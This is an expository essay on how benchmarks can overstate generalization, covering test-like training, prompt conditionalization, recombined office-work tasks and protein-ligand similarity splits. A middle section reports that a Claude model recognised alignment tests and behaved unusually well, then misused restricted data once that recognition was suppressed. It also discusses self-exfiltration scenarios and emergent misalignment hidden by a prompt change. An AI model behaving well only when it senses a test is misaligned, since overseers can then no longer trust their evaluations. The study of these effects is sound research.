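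Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same further training and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. To check the method, they trained copies of the older models on the same data. The copies gained a lead over the originals similar to the newer models' lead, and giving both groups further training removed it.

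Another experiment kept the questions the same and changed only their format. The usual versions of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, don't give the model a list of options. The evaluator instead checks which answer the model gives the highest probability of following the question. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this format. When the researchers listed the options and had the model pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. Removing the list of options from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead on that benchmark.

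The newer models seem to have led on MMLU because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had memorized the answers or known more about the subjects, their lead should have survived the change of format. Being good at multiple-choice questions helps on any such test, but it is weak evidence of how well a model answers ordinary questions. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on whether multiple-choice tests are among the settings of interest.

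Equal training also changed the models' ranking. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where one moved 21, and an average of 4.8 places on MMLU. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

Training on material close to the test also affected emergence, where a model seems to acquire an ability suddenly once it is large enough. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their pretraining reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After further training on 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly 17 times lower. Part of what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge was therefore larger models becoming able to handle the test's format without the extra training.

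### Comparing models after equal preparation

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later applied the same adjustment more widely. It tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without first giving every model the same training on each benchmark's own training set. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks' rankings put about 76% of pairs in the same order on average before the training and 88% after it.

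Equal preparation measures a model's potential, which matters to someone who plans to train it further. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still useful for judging a model that people will use as is. Equal preparation also requires suitable training data, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on which of four datasets they trained it on.

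Wang and Heckel prepare each model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. They first train the model by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. They then have it answer each test question many times, and reward the responses that agree with its most common answer. Before this preparation, models specially trained for reasoning led their base model by an average of 27%. Afterwards the lead almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage.

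Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that much of the reported progress in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But their preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training of some of the specialised models, so it may also have improved the base model's reasoning. They also prepared models on half of a benchmark and found almost the same accuracy on the other half, so memorizing individual questions was not the main cause.

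In *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026), Chen, Zhang and Hardt explain why developers might keep training for benchmarks even if all of them would prefer to stop. The developer of a slightly worse model can overtake a rival with a little training for the benchmark, and the rival can retake the lead with a little more. Eventually, further training would cost one of them more than the higher rank is worth, so that developer would do better not to train for the benchmark at all. The other can then cut back too, and the contest starts again.

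Chen and colleagues prove that their model of ordinary benchmarks generally has no stable outcome. If the organiser first gives every model enough training on the task, extra training adds so little that developers have no reason to do it. Under mild conditions, the only stable outcome then ranks the models by their underlying quality. In one case study, after every model had received 3,000 training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

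### A trait tied to the training prompt

When developers train a language model to behave in a certain way, what it learns can depend on details of the training context that are unrelated to that behaviour. Inoculation prompting makes use of this. Suppose a dataset contains playful answers in French, and a developer wants the model to learn only to answer in French. During training, the developer adds to every request an instruction to be playful. Because the instruction already accounts for the playfulness, training does less to make the model playful in general. The developer then leaves the instruction out at test time.

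But this also makes the test less similar to the training data. In 2026, researchers studied the effect of that difference in seven setups from two earlier papers. They trained some models with inoculation prompts and others with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the metal bismuth, then tested them without these prompts.

In the setup with French and playful answers, some prompts unrelated to either trait also suppressed traits. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both the French and the playfulness. Replacing it with thousands of rewordings brought back most of the French and increased the playfulness only slightly. In most of the other setups, rewording also brought back more of the unwanted trait.

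The researchers call this conditionalization, meaning that the model learns to show a trait only when the prompt resembles the one in training. The same problem arises with the photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel was always red. If every training example contains the same prompt, the rules "answer in French" and "answer in French after this prompt" fit the data equally well. Training on many different prompts makes the second rule harder to learn.

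A change of prompt can therefore look like a change in how far a trait generalizes. Some of the setups involved emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. When the model was trained on insecure code with one routine system prompt and tested with another, it showed noticeably less of this bad behaviour than when the prompt stayed the same. Someone who tested it only with the new prompt could conclude that the training had done little harm, even though the model still behaved badly under the old one.

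The effect did not hold in a setup that taught models to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, where irrelevant prompts made the traits generalize better. Each result came from a single training run, and in two setups the researchers had trouble reproducing the earlier findings. Some inoculation prompts also asked for exactly the behaviour in the training data, which left the model with little to learn. The researchers conclude that conditionalization explains part of the apparent benefit of inoculation in at least some cases, but they could not say how much.

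### Broader training scenarios and the recognition of tests

If good behaviour becomes tied to its training context, it may fail in situations that training did not cover. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on a discussion forum, therefore proposes training models on a much wider range of decisions than they face as chatbots or simple assistants. In one scenario, a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model could influence people to run the world in ways that most of them would prefer.

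The essay compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, but may fail on a wooden fork with two tines seen from below. The essay proposes varying both the decisions and the irrelevant details around them, such as the setting and the length of the conversation.

The author also sees a risk in training a model to reach approved conclusions about its own goals. If the rest of its training rewards something else, a model that reasons well might notice the conflict and resolve it the wrong way.

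Readers of the essay also objected that unusual, high-stakes scenarios tend to look artificial, so a model could learn to recognise them as tests and behave well only when it recognises one. The artificial look would then be a spurious feature, and new test scenarios written in the same way would share it. The author replied that a few similar examples would be easy to recognise and that more varied contexts should help, but was unsure how much. Another reader asked how to identify the relevant dimensions of variation in text, and the author answered that probably nobody knows.

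There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation" (quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*).

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* also describes an attempt to measure the effect by examining the model's internal activity. Researchers identified patterns related to recognising tests, including one for fake or suspicious content. During training, this pattern became more active on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model misbehaved more often. In one scenario, it normally refused to train another system on user data marked "do not use", but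 with the pattern for fake content suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

Natural variation in the patterns predicted good and bad behaviour only weakly, so test recognition explains a small part of the differences between individual responses. Even with the patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as Anthropic's earlier models, or better. Anthropic did not yet understand the mechanism, and suggested that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. If so, the good behaviour need not be a deliberate pretence, but it could still be less common in real situations without such a reminder.

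## How benchmark designers set the distance between training and test tasks

A benchmark's designer decides how similar the test tasks are to the training tasks, and this limits what the scores can show. If the test tasks nearly repeat the training tasks, a model can succeed by memorizing answers or using a shortcut. If the two sets share nothing, the model could not have learned what the test requires, so failing it does not show that the model cannot generalize. An informative test shares some structure with the training tasks but differs in other respects, and the designer has to know what is shared and what differs.

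### What a random split leaves open

Benchmark designers usually make a test set by shuffling a dataset and holding out part of it, so the held-out examples contain the same accidental regularities as the training examples. In the 85/95 example, the shortcut therefore scores about ten points higher than the core feature on the test set, and a developer who relies on that score will choose the shortcut.

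The score of 95% does not show that the model uses the shortcut either, because a model that had found a better core feature, one that is right 95% of the time in every setting, would get the same score.

A test that reverses a cue can expose a model that uses it as a shortcut. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a model that relied on colour scored nearly 99% on its training data and 14% on a test that reversed the meaning of the colours. A designer can build such a test only after identifying the cue, which is often the hard part. Designers can also decide in advance what the training tasks should teach, then write test tasks that require it in a new form.

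### Recombining rules from the training tasks

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a benchmark of office work for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as databases. The benchmark measures whether an agent improves at a job after working through a few related tasks. It has 240 tasks in 24 groups, covering customer relations, business operations, finance, healthcare, law and data analysis. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same simulated business.

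To build a group, an agent first breaks a type of work into atomic rules, which are small decision rules that a program can check one at a time. The rules are conventions of one particular company, so a model should not know them from its earlier training. The agent then scatters the rules over the five training tasks, so that each task uses only some of them, and recombines them in the five test tasks. For a group about marketing contacts, part of the plan might look like this (the assignment of rules to tasks is invented):

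| Task | Sponsors' priority | Blacklist | Duplicate contacts | Follow-up dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task 1 | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Training task 2 | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Test task 1 | ✓ | ✓ | | |

No training task combined priority with the blacklist, so an agent could not solve the test task by copying a memorized answer. It would know enough to solve the task if it had learned the two rules separately. A program grades each scoring point, so Zhou and colleagues can trace a failure to a particular rule.

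They also calibrated the difficulty by having an agent try each group:

- Without any training, the agent had to score roughly 40 to 60% on the test tasks. This excluded groups that a model could already solve and groups that were too hard.
- After the agent learned from the training tasks and their correct answers, its score had to rise by 0.1 to 0.3, or 10 to 30 percentage points. A smaller gain suggested that the rules were not learnable from the training tasks, and a larger one that they were too easy to learn.
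- The final score had to stay below 0.8, to leave room for better agents.

If a group failed, the agents that built it revised it and tried again. Six other agents then reviewed the group, and at least five had to approve it.

Zhou and colleagues tested four agents under four conditions. In three of the conditions, the agent worked through the training tasks and wrote notes on what it had learned, and a fresh copy of the agent used those notes on the test tasks. During training, the agent received either the tasks alone, the tasks and the scores of its own attempts over three rounds, or the tasks and the correct answers.

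| Model | No training | Tasks alone | Scores of its own attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.6% | 55.1% | 59.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 51.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.6% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 48.8% |

Opus 4.8 had the largest gain, 16.44 points, when it was given correct answers. Some of this gain probably did not come from learning the hidden rules. Agents that received neither answers nor scores still gained 2.6 to 6.4 points, between a quarter and a half of what the same agents gained from correct answers. The training and test tasks used the same company database, so these agents could explore it during training and learn how to search it. They may also have found hints of the rules there.

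Zhou and colleagues estimate that a fully informed agent would score 91.6%, about 24 points more than the best agent did. They estimated this by pairing GPT-5.5 with a non-expert human operator. The pair received the training tasks with their answers, notes and grading programs, then attempted the test tasks. The gap therefore includes the effects of human help and of seeing how the graders work, as well as whatever the agents failed to learn.

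### What selecting tasks for their gain does to the average

Calibration partly determines the average gain. Every group in the benchmark has already shown a gain of 10 to 30 points in a trial run, even if agents rarely learn from experience in ordinary office work. The agents that built and calibrated the groups all ran on GPT-5.5. In the final results, GPT-5.5 scored 49.4% without training and gained 15.1 points from correct answers, both within the required ranges. This suggests that the calibration worked, but an employer could not use these figures to predict how much GPT-5.5 would learn from five tasks picked at random from a real company.

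Comparisons between agents are more informative, since the selection did not require DeepSeek to gain only a third as much as Opus. Comparisons between ways of learning are less reliable because the trial runs used correct answers. The selection therefore favoured groups where correct answers help, which may have widened their lead over learning from scores.

Notes based on correct answers gave larger gains within a field than notes based on scores, but they transferred less well to other fields. Zhou and colleagues took one group of tasks each from customer relations, business operations and finance, trained an agent on each group, and tested it on all three. With notes based on correct answers, accuracy fell in five of the six transfers to another field, by up to 5.0 points. With notes based on scores, it rose in three of the six, by up to 6.5 points, and never fell by more than 1.0 point.

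The evidence for this is thin, with one group per field and five test tasks per group. The two largest gains from training on another field were both on the finance group, so they may depend on something specific to that group. They can't come from learning the finance group's hidden rules, because the training tasks from other fields did not contain them. They might come from more general working habits or from chance.

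An agent can acquire a spurious bias from written notes, without any change to the model. In a group of tasks about court administration, DeepSeek received the correct answers to the training tasks. Several answers omitted certain fees, and the agent noted that those fees should never be charged. Some dates were about 30 days apart, so it adopted 30 days as a default deadline. With these notes, it scored 73.9% when it repeated the training tasks but only 39.8% on the test tasks, where it had scored 48.4% without notes. The patterns held in the training cases but failed when the jurisdiction, date or status of a case changed. The notes would probably have raised its score on a test that kept those details the same.

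GPT-5.5 did much better in a group of tasks about engineering projects, where its score rose from 51.2% to 80.2%. Its notes recorded conditions as well as actions, such as removing cancelled and duplicate projects before counting the rest. This rule still worked when the test tasks listed different projects.

### Splits based on measured similarity

A designer must list rules before recombining them. This is easy for someone who writes the rules, as in *GDPevo*, or generates pictures of coloured shapes, but harder with existing tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe another benchmark, EvoAgentBench, whose designers mapped the abilities that existing tasks require. The designers split the tasks into 528 for training and 267 for testing, and checked that the training tasks taught the procedures needed for every test task.

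In chemistry and biology, nobody has a complete list of the rules, so designers usually measure how close each test example is to the nearest training example and group the results by distance. A current example is drug design, where researchers need to know how a small molecule (a ligand) sits in a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together.

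*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures published after 30 September 2021, when the training data of four leading models ended. Structures published after that date can still resemble the training data, so the researchers scored each test structure's similarity to the training data from 0 to 100. They multiplied the fraction of the protein's pocket that a training structure shares by how well the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. The score is therefore high only if the training structure has a similar ligand sitting in a similar way in a similar pocket. For example, a training structure that shares 80% of the pocket and has a ligand overlap of 50% gives a similarity of 40.

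About 75% of the ligands had a similarity above 50, so a test set chosen by date alone would have been mostly close matches. In PoseBusters, an older benchmark, 87% of the structures were above 50. Developers had also used separate limits on protein and ligand similarity, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that both missed many close matches. Two proteins can have quite different sequences and still bind the same ligand in the same way.

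All four models succeeded more often on structures closer to their training data. To check whether the less similar structures were simply harder to predict, Škrinjar and colleagues had a conventional physics-based program place the ligands, giving it the correct protein shape and the location of the pocket. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the less similar structures were not harder by this measure.

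They also tried placing each ligand where a similar one sat in the closest training structure. On structures very similar to the training data, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold3. Nobody could use the method in practice, because finding the closest structure requires knowing the answer. But the result shows that a high score on familiar structures is not evidence that a model does more than copy.

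A model can also improve its overall score without generalizing any better. The newer Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more database entries than Boltz-1, so more of the test structures had a close match in its training data. At a given level of similarity, however, Boltz-2 showed no clear improvement. An average over all the test structures would have mixed the effect of these closer matches with any change in the model's ability.

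The distance can even change the ranking of models. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, tested several models on FoldBench, a general benchmark, and on a low-similarity part of Runs N' Poses:

| Model | FoldBench, proteins with ligands | Low-similarity part of Runs N' Poses |
|---|---|---|
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| AlphaFold3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |

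AlphaFold3 was the worst of the three on FoldBench and the best on the unfamiliar structures, though it only narrowly beat ESMFold2 there. The two benchmarks differ in more than similarity, so similarity may not explain the whole drop. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* (2026) reports a comparable change with short protein fragments. Boltz-2 was the most accurate model on a dataset that overlapped with its training data, but did slightly worse than two older models on an independent dataset.

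### A test can be close by one measure and distant by another

Other results seem to contradict the finding that co-folding models depend on similar training data. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested models on unpublished structures of 489 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional program. AlphaFold3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled the most similar Mac1 ligand public before the training cutoff. Kim and colleagues conclude that co-folding can work for ligands unlike those in the training data.

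But the protein was the same throughout, and up to 326 structures of it with other ligands were public before the models' training cutoff. The pocket was therefore very similar to the training data, even though the ligands were not. A few of the ligands changed the protein's shape, and AlphaFold3 predicted only 4 of 19 cases of one such change and none of 20 cases of another. Its success with new ligands was mostly in cases where the pocket kept its usual shape.

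The term "out-of-distribution" does not distinguish between Kim and colleagues' test and Škrinjar and colleagues' test, which are useful in different situations. The first suits a company that already has many structures of one protein and wants to try new molecules on it. The least similar structures in the second are a better guide for a company starting on an unfamiliar pocket.

Similarity is also an imperfect guide to whether a prediction is correct. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, had seven models predict each structure 25 times and measured how well the predictions agreed. Agreement separated correct from incorrect predictions with an average AUC of 0.866, better than any of three measures of similarity to the training data. Two compared only the protein or only the ligand, and the third was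 the one from Runs N' Poses.

Designers can group test examples by similarity without knowing the underlying rules, but they need a similarity measure that counts the right features. Recombination makes success easier to interpret because the designer knows which rules the test requires. However, recombination doesn't control for anything else that the training and test tasks share, such as the database in *GDPevo* or the style of the agents that wrote the tasks.

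### Does in-distribution accuracy predict out-of-distribution accuracy?

Designing a distant test would matter less if the ordinary test already ranked models correctly, and *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) found evidence that it often does. The study covered more than 100,000 models and 60 differences between training and test distributions, for both images and text. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but when each model's accuracy there is plotted against its accuracy on the original test, on axes that stretch the ends of the scale, the points often lie close to a rising line. The line was largely the same for different model designs, training methods and amounts of data. The thesis also discusses cases where the relationship was weaker.

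On this evidence, a developer who wants a model that does well on out-of-distribution (OOD) data should choose the one with the best in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and some researchers have recommended this. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this advice can fail and that common research methods hide the failures.

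Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They started with ten networks that differed only in random seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten more seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 models with a penalty that made them rely on different features from one another.

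Among models built on the same starting network, OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. The decline was clearest in the models trained with the penalty, but it was also visible on careful inspection in nearly all the ordinary ones. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ordinary models from all ten networks and kept only those trained for ten passes, the decline disappeared from the plot. These models had almost the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracies, a pattern an earlier study had reported.

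Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships in four of five other datasets as well. One was Waterbirds, where the result is less surprising because the dataset's creators planted the shortcut and the OOD score is the worst-group accuracy. Another contained abstracts of research papers, with training and test papers from different periods. They do not claim to know how common inverse relationships are.

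The 85/95 example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a model follows the spurious feature in a fraction w of the cases where the two features disagree, and the core feature in the rest. If the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction q of the test examples, then

accuracy = 0.85 + w × (q − 0.85)

| Share of disagreements decided by the spurious feature (w) | ID test (q = 0.95) | OOD test (q = 0.90) | OOD test (q = 0.50) |
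|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 50% |

The models with better ID accuracy also have better OOD accuracy on the test with q = 0.90, but the same models have worse OOD accuracy on the test with q = 0.50. Teney and colleagues likewise expect a positive relationship between ID and OOD accuracy when the shift is mild and an inverse one when it is larger. They expect every model to do badly under the most extreme shifts.

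The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy also depends on how the models differ. If they all ignore the spurious feature and vary only in how well they recognise the core one, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy at every value of q. A study that compares many model designs might mostly capture differences of this kind because, as Teney and colleagues point out, different designs can share the same inductive biases. Their own models had similar designs but relied on different features, and they showed the inverse relationship.

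A researcher who chooses models by ID accuracy would keep only the bottom row of the table, miss the model that scores 85% when q is 0.50, and conclude that 50% is the best possible score there. Teney and colleagues found this mistake in published work. In one case, researchers tuned every method for ID accuracy and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but their models all had ID scores of 98 to 99%, a range too narrow to reveal one.

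Researchers have also tried to predict OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the test changes the balance of subgroups defined by a strong spurious correlation. They worked much better when the subgroups were not defined by one, so developers cannot rely on these methods to warn them that a spurious correlation will reduce OOD accuracy.

### Several distances and named features

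Even when labelled OOD data is available, a score on one such test can be misleading. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* includes two language models that both learned from 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from a dataset called SNLI. The table gives average accuracies over three training runs, on tests where guessing would score 50%:

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
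|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT would seem to generalize much better if SciTail were the only out-of-distribution test than if PAWS were, because it did no better than guessing on PAWS. A benchmark should therefore report results on several tests and explain how each differs from the training data.

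A benchmark with a measure of similarity can report a separate score for each range of similarity. Blopig's *Pose Prediction*, a post by a research group that works on proteins, says the group divided the PoseBusters results into high, medium and low similarity because a single overall figure can hide important differences. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version of the benchmark of that name on a dataset-sharing site, divides 2,073 structures into eight ranges, with 76 structures in the least similar range and 477 in the most similar. About 71% of the structures have a similarity above 50, so they dominate any overall average. A model that failed on all 76 of the least similar structures would lose less than 4 points overall.

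Two test sets can be equally far from the training data even though the same cue helps in one and misleads in the other, so distance alone does not reveal a shortcut. If the designer suspects a cue, the benchmark should also report accuracy separately for examples where the cue is right, wrong and absent. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* does this for a planted cue about actors in text. It compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, a method meant to discourage reliance on correlations that vary between training environments.

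| Cue in the test examples | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Right | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Wrong | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The accuracy of ordinary training varies by almost 30 points depending on the cue, compared with about 5 points for the alternative. An equally weighted average of the three rows would hide this difference and favor ordinary training, 73.4% to 70.4%. The separate figures let a reader choose between the models based on how often the cue will be wrong in use.

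A test that contains only examples with misleading cues can also miss a loss of accuracy on examples without them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers further trained two models that answer questions about images. As the training data included more kinds of spurious correlation, accuracy improved on examples with kinds the models had not trained on, but fell on examples with no spurious correlation. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned new shortcuts.

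Benchmarks that measure learning should report the score without training beside the final score, as *GDPevo* does. If the designers selected or revised tasks to produce a gain, they could also publish the gain on the original candidate tasks, which would show how much of the average gain came from selection or revision.

Dividing the results makes each figure less certain. With 76 structures and a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 5 points, so differences of a few points between models could easily be due to chance. Very small groups make the problem much worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined methods for correcting shortcuts, mostly using validation data with only two examples in each minority group. Accuracy averaged over the groups overestimated performance on the test data and was sometimes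 highest for the wrong settings. With two equally common labels, a model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting both examples right. If 20 models guess independently, the chance that at least one gets both right is over 99%.
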